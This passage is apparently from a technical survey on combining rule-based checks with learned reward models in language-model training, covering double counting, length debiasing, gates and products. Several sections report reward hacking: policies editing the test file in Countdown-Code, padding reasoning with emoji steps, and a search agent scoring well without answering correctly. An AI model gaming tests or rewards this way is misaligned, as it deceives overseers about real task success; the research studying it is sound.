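The safety rules had plenty to add to a helpfulness-only reward model, but they may add much less to one trained on broader preferences. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at OpenAI to write rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices. For a reward model based on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies well, one of the best rubrics included refusing unsafe requests and keeping refusals under 60 words without excessive apology. The 2024 rules reward much the same behaviors, so adding them to such a model with their old weights would probably count those behaviors twice. A rubric like this shows what to check, but it describes the reward model only approximately, and the weight still has to come from a fit or from edited pairs.

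Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, instead used rules to label the reward model's training comparisons. From a pool of 100 safety rules, their method picks five that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differ most. The response with the higher average score on those rules becomes the preferred one. Reinforcement learning then uses only the resulting reward model. This avoids adding a separate rule score to the learned reward, but the rules affect the policy only to the extent that the reward model learns them from the labels. Mu and colleagues had added their rules directly to avoid that loss. Adding the same rules by hand later would count them twice, because the labels already reflect them.

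*AutoRule* also adds rule-based rewards to the learned model's reward, but it doesn't fit their weights. Its automatically extracted rules agree well with the preference dataset. This suggests that the rules are good, but it also means that a reward model trained on those preferences is likely to reward many of the same things already.

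## Removing the component from the learned model

Mu and colleagues kept their learned model unchanged and fitted the rule weights to it, so each rule's weight depended on what the model already rewarded. The opposite approach removes the component from the learned model. If the model has learned $x + q$ and the developer can remove the $x$, adding $w \cdot x$ gives passing the check a total weight of exactly $w$. A company that wants failing a security check to count as much as losing two units of quality can then set $w = 2$, however much its labellers value the check.

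A developer can remove the component from the labels, or from the reward model during or after training. Most published work concerns length, because reward models often score longer responses too highly and length is easy to measure. Researchers usually remove length without adding a hand-written length term afterwards, so their results are evidence only about the removal.

### Asking for one judgement at a time

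If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. A labeller who has to pick the better response must weigh helpfulness against safety, and the reward model learns that trade-off. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked labellers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each response as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm.

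Labellers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. Reinforcement learning then maximised the reward while holding the average cost below a limit. The weight on cost rose while the average cost was above the limit and fell once it was below. Seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave worse results. After three rounds of labelling and training, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%.

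A hand-written safety check could replace the cost model, and it could give two harmless responses the same score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the ranking used to train the cost model pushes the cost of one response above the other even when both are harmless. Dai and colleagues added a loss term meant to keep both costs on the safe side of zero, but the newer paper gives examples of safe responses that their model scored as unsafe.

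*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found that separate labels led to better results on both qualities than single labels. However, the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

Asking labellers separate questions keeps their opinion of the check out of the data, but the model can still use the check as a stand-in for good writing. Comparing only responses that both pass or both fail prevents this, because passing then can't predict which response wins. These pairs can't remove any weight on the check that the network learned in earlier training, however, so the developer still needs edited pairs to test for it.

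### Giving the component its own term

Another option is to let the model learn the component's weight in a separate term and then delete that term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(c\,\Delta x + \Delta g\big)$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta g$ are the differences between A and B in the component and in the rest of the score. After fitting, the developer keeps only $g$. But if $g$ is a neural network that can also detect whether code passes, the data don't determine $c$, as with the learned scale in the residual method. Deleting the term could then remove the whole component or none of it.

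Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, deal with this by training two outputs, or heads, on top of one language model. The sum of the quality head $r^Q$ and the length head $r^L$ has to predict people's preferences, and an extra loss pushes length into the second head:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $L$ is the response's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. Another penalty keeps the two heads from reading the same features. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

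On held-out data, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the pairs by length shows a larger change.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer response | Accuracy when people chose the shorter response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Combined with the table, this implies that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, down from 78% for the ordinary model. It still favoured length more often than people did, despite a correlation near zero. A likely reason is that the loss measures correlation across responses to many different prompts, while each preference compares two responses to the same prompt. If prompts that call for long answers tend to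 get lower scores, this can offset the preference for longer responses within each prompt and bring the overall correlation close to zero. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, warn about this problem with length corrections in general. A developer should therefore measure the correlation within prompts.

The quality head was nevertheless a better training signal. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on it scored higher at nearly every average response length than policies trained on the ordinary reward, even when that reward included a tuned length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar average length also preferred those from policies trained on the quality head.

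#### Length-controlled evaluation

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a deletable term to correct a leaderboard. AlpacaEval asks GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge likes long answers so much that telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Dubois and colleagues fitted

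$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_i\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is each model's general strength, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $i$. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

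With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The rest of this model has little room to encode length, because it has only a few parameters per chatbot and one per instruction.

The researchers also found a way to inflate the win rate. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that did well at about the baseline's length. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed those losses to length, so removing the length term raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient brought it down to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that the estimate is reliable only if each model has produced both long and short answers.

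### Subtracting what the component predicts

A developer who can't retrain the model can correct its scores. The usual method regresses the learned score $R$ on the component over a reference set of responses and subtracts the fitted part:

$$R' = R - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}\, x$$

This is a projection, and it leaves $R'$ uncorrelated with $x$ on that reference set.

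Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a similar step into their reward model, ArmoRM. It rates each response on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and then averages the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and since the weights can't be negative, the average would have risen with it too. The researchers therefore replaced each rating $r_i$ with

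$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

and chose $\lambda_i$ to make its rank correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary model it was built from. That gain reflects the whole design, because they did not test the adjustment separately.

The correction can be lost if the scores are later converted into preference pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found more length bias in policies trained with DPO and a related method, which convert ArmoRM's scores into pairs, than in policies trained directly on the scores. Pairs record only which response scored higher, not by how much, so even if the scores are uncorrelated with the component, the pairs may not be.

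A straight line may also fit badly, since the fiftieth extra word can matter more than the thousandth. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a curve by local regression, which estimates the average score at each length mainly from responses of similar length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The best version, which also included a fixed length penalty, raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average.

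#### How removal takes quality with it

Huang and colleagues assume that length is unrelated to true quality. Suppose instead that quality rises by 0.3 on average with each extra 100 words, because longer answers tend to be more complete, and that a reward model measures quality perfectly. The regression slope is then 0.3 per 100 words, and subtracting the length term biases a previously unbiased model against longer answers. A 300-word answer loses 0.6 relative to a 100-word one, so it scores higher only if its quality is more than 0.6 higher.

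The same thing happens with the check. Suppose the model has learned $x + q$, and passing responses are better written by 0.6 on average. They then score 1.6 higher on average, and the projection subtracts all 1.6, including the 0.6 that comes from better writing.

| Weight subtracted from $x + q$ | What remains | Total after adding $1 \cdot x$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $x + q$ | $2x + q$ |
| 1, the effect of changing only $x$ | $q$ | $x + q$ |
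| 1.6, everything $x$ predicts | $q - 0.6x$ | $0.4x + q$ |

In the last row, passing is worth only 0.4 even though the designer gave it a weight of 1, so the component is undercounted instead of counted twice. Response B should lead A by 0.3 but leads by 0.9. A passing response with a quality of 0.8 should beat B by 0.3 but loses by 0.3.

The developer should therefore subtract the weight found with edited pairs, not the slope of a simple regression. Adding other features to the regression also helps. In the example, adding a perfect measure of writing quality would lower the coefficient from 1.6 to 1, and a rough measure would lower it by less.

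There is some evidence of this drawback. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that both a length penalty and the local regression often lowered accuracy on pairs where the better response was longer, while raising it on the others. The change in overall accuracy therefore depends on how common each kind of pair is in the test.

#### Editing the model's internal representation

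Most reward models compute their score in a last step that is linear, $r = v^\top h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response and $v$ is a list of fixed weights. *HARVE* (2026) notes that this makes it possible to remove an unwanted influence geometrically. If $p$ is the direction in which $h$ moves when the component changes, scaled to length 1, the edited representation is

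$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Fein and colleagues found a direction for length by comparing short correct answers to school maths problems with wordier versions of the same answers. Because correctness stayed the same, the direction should contain less real quality than one found by regression on ordinary responses. They tested how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes low enough that a concise wrong answer scored higher. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, and had apparently overcorrected. Removing the direction narrowed the accuracy gap between wordy and concise answers for both kinds of model, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. The method did not work well for sycophancy, which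 no single direction captured.

The component does not have to be removed completely. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts $v$ instead of $h$, and sets the size of the adjustment by weighing the change in scores against the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences.

### Removal compared with a residual

The residual method gets the total right, but its correction mixes the quality of the response with an adjustment to the hand-written weight. If the designer gives the check a weight of 3, the correction is $q - 2x$. A low value may then mean that the response is badly written, or only that it passes the check and the network is cancelling the designer's excess weight. The correction therefore can't serve as a measure of quality or work with a different check.

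Successful removal leaves $q$, which a developer can log, reuse and combine with any check. The developer can also change $w$ without refitting anything, but nothing corrects a bad choice of $w$. For example, with a weight of 3, response A scores higher than B although most people prefer B. Removal therefore suits components whose weight is a matter of policy, or that labellers can't judge, such as a robot's battery wear. The residual method is better if the preferences should determine the weight.

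The right weight may also depend on the prompt. *CoLD* (2025) describes Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which separates length from the rest of the reward and then recombines the two based on the prompt. Length can then have some weight when the prompt asks for a detailed report and none when it asks a yes-or-no question.

### Using the reasons people give

A preference label records which behaviour someone preferred but not why. If the larger of two cubes is always red in the training data, a robot's reward model can fit every choice using colour alone. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collect a short reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to separate the part of the reward it explains from the rest.

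A network turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and a frozen language model turns the task description and the reason into vectors $\theta$ and $\psi$. The reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top \theta$. Projecting $\phi(\tau)$ onto the reason splits this into

$$r_{\parallel} = \frac{(\phi(\tau)^\top \psi)(\psi^\top \theta)}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}, \qquad r_{\perp} = \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - r_{\parallel}$$

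The Bradley–Terry loss uses only $r_{\parallel}$, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. In the strict version, a second loss pushes $r_{\perp}$ to be equal for the two trajectories. A looser version only requires $r_{\parallel}$ to differ by more than $r_{\perp}$ does, which suits people who have several reasons for a choice. A third term limits $r_{\parallel}$'s share of the reward.

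Hwang and colleagues trained on cubes whose colour always matched their size within each task, then swapped the colours. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly after the swap.

| Task and training data | Without reasons | With reasons, strict version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the larger cube, two tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Place the larger cube, two tasks | 82.0% | 94.0% |
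| Pick up the larger cube, two tasks, camera images | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Pull the larger cube, four tasks | 90.7% | 86.0% |

Accuracy on the first task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Removing the loss on $r_{\perp}$ lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average in the two-task tests, so most of the benefit came from keeping other features out of the explanation. On a task the model had not trained on, reasons raised accuracy from 54.7% to 66.3%.

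ReCouPLe keeps the part of the reward that the reason explains. To avoid double counting, a developer would instead collect reasons such as "the code runs", remove the part of the reward along the direction of those reasons, and add the hand-written check. Hwang and colleagues did not try this. Their reasons were supplied by a program, and in the cube tests every reason referred to size. People may give vague reasons, or mention only the check when the writing also swayed them.

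### Whether removal lasts through reinforcement learning

A correlation of zero on one set of responses may not hold on others, and reinforcement learning soon produces different responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested this on a learned score that favoured short maths answers, training the same policy with four strengths of correction, from none to full. Response length changed by −35% with no correction, −4% and +13% with the two intermediate strengths, and +34% with full correction. Full correction therefore lengthened responses by about as much as no correction shortened them.

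After debiasing, score still correlated with length, but in opposite directions for correct answers (−0.26) and incorrect ones (+0.22), so an average over both groups would hide most of the dependence. The fully corrected run still improved in accuracy, peaking at 29.2% on the AIME 2026 maths competition, compared with 21.2% before training and a peak of 25.0% for a policy trained on every correct label.

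Penalising one feature can also push the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model for 600 steps on a learned reward minus a length penalty, using four seeds for each of three penalty strengths. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. If a reward model gives higher scores for both length and a confident tone, the policy can still raise its score through tone when length is penalised. The experiment used a fixed penalty rather than a projection, but a projection also leaves the weights on other features in place.

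Other tests had better results. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards according to length kept the average at 1,178 and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that policies trained on its length-debiased reward model kept their reasoning and knowledge. But on a separate benchmark, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.468 with length, the lowest of the methods compared.

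There is less evidence on formatting. Huang and colleagues subtracted the part of the learned reward that could be predicted from the number of headers, lists and bold phrases, and RewardBench scores rose by almost 2 points on average. They did not train a policy on the adjusted reward.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful removal from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true reward of every response is known. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out those failures. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, either by training them or by picking the best of several samples, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. If a developer has added a hand-written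 component, it makes sense to repeat the edited-pair test on the new responses, because the learned model may reward the component in these responses even if it did not in the earlier ones.

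## Gates, products and limited sums

A developer can also leave the learned model unchanged and limit when, or by how much, its score can change the total. The usual aim is to stop the policy from making up for a failed check with a high learned score. A gate adds the learned score only if the response passes the check. A product multiplies the learned score by the check's result. Another option keeps the learned score within a narrow band, around 0 for responses that fail and around 1 for those that pass.

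The table applies each form to response A, which passes the check, and response B, which fails it but is better written. The learned model's score is exactly $x + q$.

| Combination | Total for A | Total for B | What makes up for failing the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned score alone | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 unit of quality |
| Simple addition | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2 units of quality |
| Gate | 2.2 | 0 | Nothing |
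| Product | 1.2 | 0 | Nothing |
| Learned score confined to ±0.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Nothing |

All three restricted forms put A first, although most people prefer B. Under these forms, no amount of quality makes up for a failed check. That rule is reasonable for a maths problem, where an elegant derivation of the wrong answer is of little use, but harder to defend for a rough sketch of a program with one small bug.

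Sometimes a gate is needed because the second score is meaningless unless the first check passes. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Python and rewarded them for a good score from Pylint, a program that looks for errors and poor style. They ran Pylint only on code that Python could parse, because Pylint's score is unreliable on code that doesn't parse.

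A product is less strict than a gate if the check gives partial credit. If B passes nine tests out of ten, its total is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is higher than A's 1.2. B ranks above A whenever it passes more than 80% of the tests.

Products also depend on where the learned score's zero is. Subtracting 2 from every learned score doesn't change how well the scores fit people's choices, but it changes A's product to −0.8 and leaves B's at 0, so failing gets the higher reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) show in *Right in the Right Way* that the expected reward under a product is the pass rate times the average learned score of passing responses. If that average is −0.5, raising the pass rate from 20% to 80% lowers the expected reward from −0.1 to −0.4. A learned score therefore has to be positive before it goes into a product.

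### The overlap that remains

None of this reveals what the learned model already rewards. Under the gate, a passing response earns 1 from the check, another 1 because the learned model also rewards passing the check, and its quality score. Every passing response gets the same extra point, so the order doesn't change. But A leads B by 2.2, instead of the 1.2 it would lead by if the learned model scored only quality. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the extra point raises A's share from 92% to 99%.

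Confining the learned score removes this particular overlap if the check is pass-or-fail and the developer rescales the scores of passing and failing responses separately, because the rescaling removes whatever all the passing responses have in common.

The gate does not prevent double counting in other components. Suppose labellers subtract 0.2 for each extra 100 words, and the developer adds a length penalty of the same size inside the gate. Two responses pass, and one is 100 words longer but would score 0.3 higher if length were ignored. Its score from the learned model is 0.1 higher, but after the added penalty its total is 0.1 lower. The gate does not correct this because both responses pass it.

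### When easy components take over a sum

In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a failure that led him to use a gate. He was training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of five hand-written components: word overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

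By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to raise its score by searching tidily and citing its sources, without answering correctly. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that responses were being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again.

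His remedy was a smooth gate:

$$r = c + c\,\sigma(c)\,a$$

Here $c$ is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the weighted sum of the other four components. The factor $c\,\sigma(c)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $c = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A nearly correct answer still gets some credit for good searching, whereas with a hard gate it would get none.

The gate also switches off the penalties, so twenty pointless searches don't lower the reward if the answer is completely wrong. If the penalties are large enough to take $a$ below about −1.4, a perfect answer gets a lower reward than a wrong one. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the other components. For that case, Verma recommends training on worked examples first or giving partial credit for correctness.

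It is unclear how much of the collapse the sum caused. In a later ablation, the ungated sum did worse than the gated reward but didn't collapse. Those runs also used a technique for keeping the model's outputs varied. Rewarding correctness alone led to collapse and many unnecessary searches.

Ouyang and colleagues saw easy components dominate in code generation too. Their two models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, write a program by filling in masked text over many passes. The researchers supplemented a reward for passing unit tests with various mixtures of rewards for code in the right format, valid syntax, a good Pylint score and similarity to a reference solution. The format and syntax rewards soon rose close to their maximum, while the test reward stayed low.

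| Model | LiveCodeBench accuracy, tests only | With added components, five mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffuCoder | 14.9% | 8.4% to 10.8% |
| Dream-Coder | 3.6% | 3.9% to 11.1% |

Their explanation is that the tests already gave DiffuCoder a useful signal, which the extra components disturbed, but Dream-Coder was learning so little from the tests that other signals helped.

The researchers call the effect reward dominance, but a component's share of the total is a poor guide to its influence. They trained the models with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. If all the responses have valid syntax, the syntax reward cancels out. So any harm must come from early training, before the easy components level off, or from components that still vary. This makes it puzzling that adding the format reward alone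 cut DiffuCoder's accuracy to 8.9%. The researchers used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

All the components in both projects were hand-written, so neither project tests double counting with a learned preference model.

### A sum and a product compared

In their method, VARL, Damani and colleagues train a second model, the discriminator, to tell human-written solutions from the policy's own. The reward is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the solution, multiplied by 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. They compared this product with the sum of the two numbers.

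In bug fixing, the choice made little difference. The discriminator pushed the policy towards small, human-looking edits under either form. VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as people's, while a model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite the whole program.

The choice mattered much more in a task called Countdown-Code. The model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. It returns both its solution and the file that tests that solution, so it can cheat by editing the test. The following invented figures show why the sum fails.

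| Response | Check | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edited test | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Under the sum, cheating receives twice the reward of an honest failure and is far easier than solving the problem. Under the product, cheating receives a tenth of the reward for an honest solution. With the product, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Models trained first to imitate the demonstrations and then on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time at every KL penalty tested.

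Here the learned score guarded against a faulty check, the reverse of the usual reason for a gate. This worked partly because the discriminator kept training alongside the policy. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it. A preference model fixed during training couldn't adapt this way.

VARL also avoids most overlap with the check, because of how its discriminator was trained rather than because of the product. The policy outputs that Damani and colleagues used to train the discriminator had all passed the check. Human solutions normally pass too, so passing did not help distinguish the two, and training did little to make the discriminator reward it. A developer could train a discriminator this way and use a sum instead of a product.

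### Confining the learned score to a band

Tao and colleagues developed the confined score for maths problems, in a method called HERO. For each problem they sample a group of answers, split them by the checker's verdict, and rescale the learned scores $R$ within each part:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, \dfrac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} & \text{if the answer fails} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\, \dfrac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

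In this formula, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are half the widths of the two bands, and the minimum and maximum are taken only over answers with the same verdict. With both at 0.05, failing answers score from −0.05 to 0.05 and passing ones from 0.95 to 1.05. If $\alpha + \beta$ is more than 1, the bands overlap and a failing answer can outscore a passing one. At 0.6 each, the failing answer B could score as much as 0.6 and the passing answer A as little as 0.4.

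HERO also gives more weight to problems where the learned scores vary more. The next table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, so GPT-4o judged them.

| Training reward | Average on four easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
| --- | --- | --- |
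| Learned score alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sums, three weightings | 55.9% to 58.7% | 60.2% to 61.4% |
| HERO without the weighting of problems | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison with the sums because neither used problem weighting. In that row, HERO scores about 2 points higher than the sums on the first measure and about 8 points higher on the second.

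The two signals overlapped. On a typical problem with both passing and failing answers, the learned model scored a random passing answer above a random failing one 92% of the time. But double counting probably doesn't explain the sums' poor results, because the benchmarks measure only correctness, which is the component the sums would have counted twice.

Unbounded learned scores are a more likely cause. When Tao and colleagues trained on the learned score alone with hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%. Adding a check worth at most 1 point has little effect on scores that large, and Tao and colleagues don't mention rescaling the scores before adding the check.

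Most of HERO's benefit came from grading the failing answers, which raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked benchmarks and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard set. If every answer to a problem fails, the checker alone gives GRPO nothing to compare. Checkers also reject many correct answers. On 750 answers to the hard problems, three rule-based checkers recognised only 10%, 39% and 68% of the correct ones. HERO can rank a wrongly rejected answer above other failures but, with narrow bands, not above a passing answer. The narrow bands worked best on easily checked problems, while bands of ±0.1 or ±0.2 worked better on a mixture.

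The limit can disappear if the training algorithm rescales rewards again. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Four failing answers with scores of −0.05, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.05 become −1.3, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.3, about as far apart as a mixture of passes and failures would be. The learned score then has full influence on problems where no answer passed. The division would also cancel any weight that multiplies all the rewards for a problem. A developer who wants the band to limit the learned score's influence should leave the division out, as Damani and colleagues did for VARL.

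### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A learned score for each step of a solution is harder to limit because the policy can add more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added two learned rewards to a success reward for a correct final answer. One comes from an outcome model that estimates whether the whole solution is correct, and the other from a process model that scores every step.

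Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 30.6% with or without the outcome model. The learned reward overlaps almost completely with the success reward. The success reward had a weight of 5 and the learned reward a weight of 1, so an accurate outcome model raises the weight on correctness from 5 to about 6. The reward has no other goal, so the extra weight only makes the KL penalty slightly weaker by comparison.

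Adding the process model's scores reduced accuracy from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model being trained had learned to pad its solutions with steps that contained a single word or an emoji, each of which earned a little more reward.

The researchers tried two remedies. With $p_k$ as the score of step $k$, Clip replaces it with

$$\min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

so a step that scores above the threshold $\eta$ earns nothing and a worse one loses points. Delta replaces it with $p_k - p_{k+1}$, the difference from the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its own score and the last gets none. The intermediate scores cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, and the total is just the first step's score however long the solution is.

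Suppose one solution has five good steps, each scoring 0.9, and a correct answer. Another has 25 filler steps, each scoring 0.5, and a wrong answer.

| Process reward | Correct solution | Padded wrong solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Clip, with $\eta = 0.8$ | 5 | −7.5 |
| Delta | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Using Clip and then Delta gave 31.4% on MATH, 0.9 points above the success reward alone. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the combination also helped five other models on nearly every measure. The remedies clearly prevent the collapse, but the process model then adds only a modest improvement.

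Later papers support limiting these rewards but use different methods. *Stop Summation* (2025) scores a solution by its worst step, so extra steps can't raise the total. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), adding an average of the step scores to the outcome reward gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for the outcome reward alone. The policy could still raise the average by writing wordy, repetitive steps. Using the process model only to select which responses to train on gave 40.2%.

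Another option is to limit how long the process reward is used. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of video-editing agents, the outcome reward began to fall after 30 updates when the process reward had a fixed weight. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average score on three kinds of task to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on the outcome reward alone.

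### Adding log-probabilities

A softer restriction reduces the value of further improvement once a response is already good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good on some property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's score. They take the logarithm for each property and add:

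$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, $u$ is therefore the log-probability that the response is good on every property. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary zero point, which causes problems when scores are multiplied.

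In the paper's example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Under the transformed sum, the first response has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second has a 45% chance, so the balanced response scores higher. A strict gate is the extreme case, where the probability of passing is either 1 or 0 and a failure rules the response out.

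Independence fails when the properties overlap. If 80% of people would call a response good, and two reward models both reflect that same judgement, the chance that it is good on both is still 80%, but the formula multiplies 80% by 80% and gives 64%.

The same error can reverse the order of A and B. Suppose the reference response passes the check and has a quality of 1, and the check's one point counts as a Bradley–Terry gap.

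| What the learned model scores | A: check × learned | B: check × learned | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only, $q$ | 0.50 × 0.31 = 0.16 | 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.17 | B |
| Check and quality, $x + q$ | 0.50 × 0.31 = 0.16 | 0.27 × 0.38 = 0.10 | A |

B narrowly wins without overlap, as it does with people. With overlap, B's failure on the check lowers both of its probabilities, while A's stay the same because A matches the reference there.

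The transformation makes overlap matter less for responses that are already good. One more point of raw reward adds about 0.81 to the transformed reward for a response two points below the reference, 0.38 at the reference and 0.08 two points above it. When two rewards share a component, most of the extra weight from counting it twice therefore goes to poor responses and very little to excellent ones. The choice of reference also determines how much weight each property gets. If one property has a low reference, its reward levels off early and training concentrates on the others.

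Wang and colleagues tested the method with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how often responses beat the starting policy's median on both properties. The method did better on this measure than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every distance from the starting policy. It also did better when they picked the best of several samples from the starting policy. This leaves little room for reward hacking, so the way of combining the scores probably helped in itself. They judged the responses with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' mistakes. Neither reward was hand-written, and the researchers didn't vary how much the two overlapped.

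## Overlap among several written criteria

A rubric can double count on its own, before anyone adds a learned reward model to it. Most rubric rewards are the weighted share of criteria that a response satisfies:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. If three criteria measure the same component, its effective weight is the sum of their three weights.

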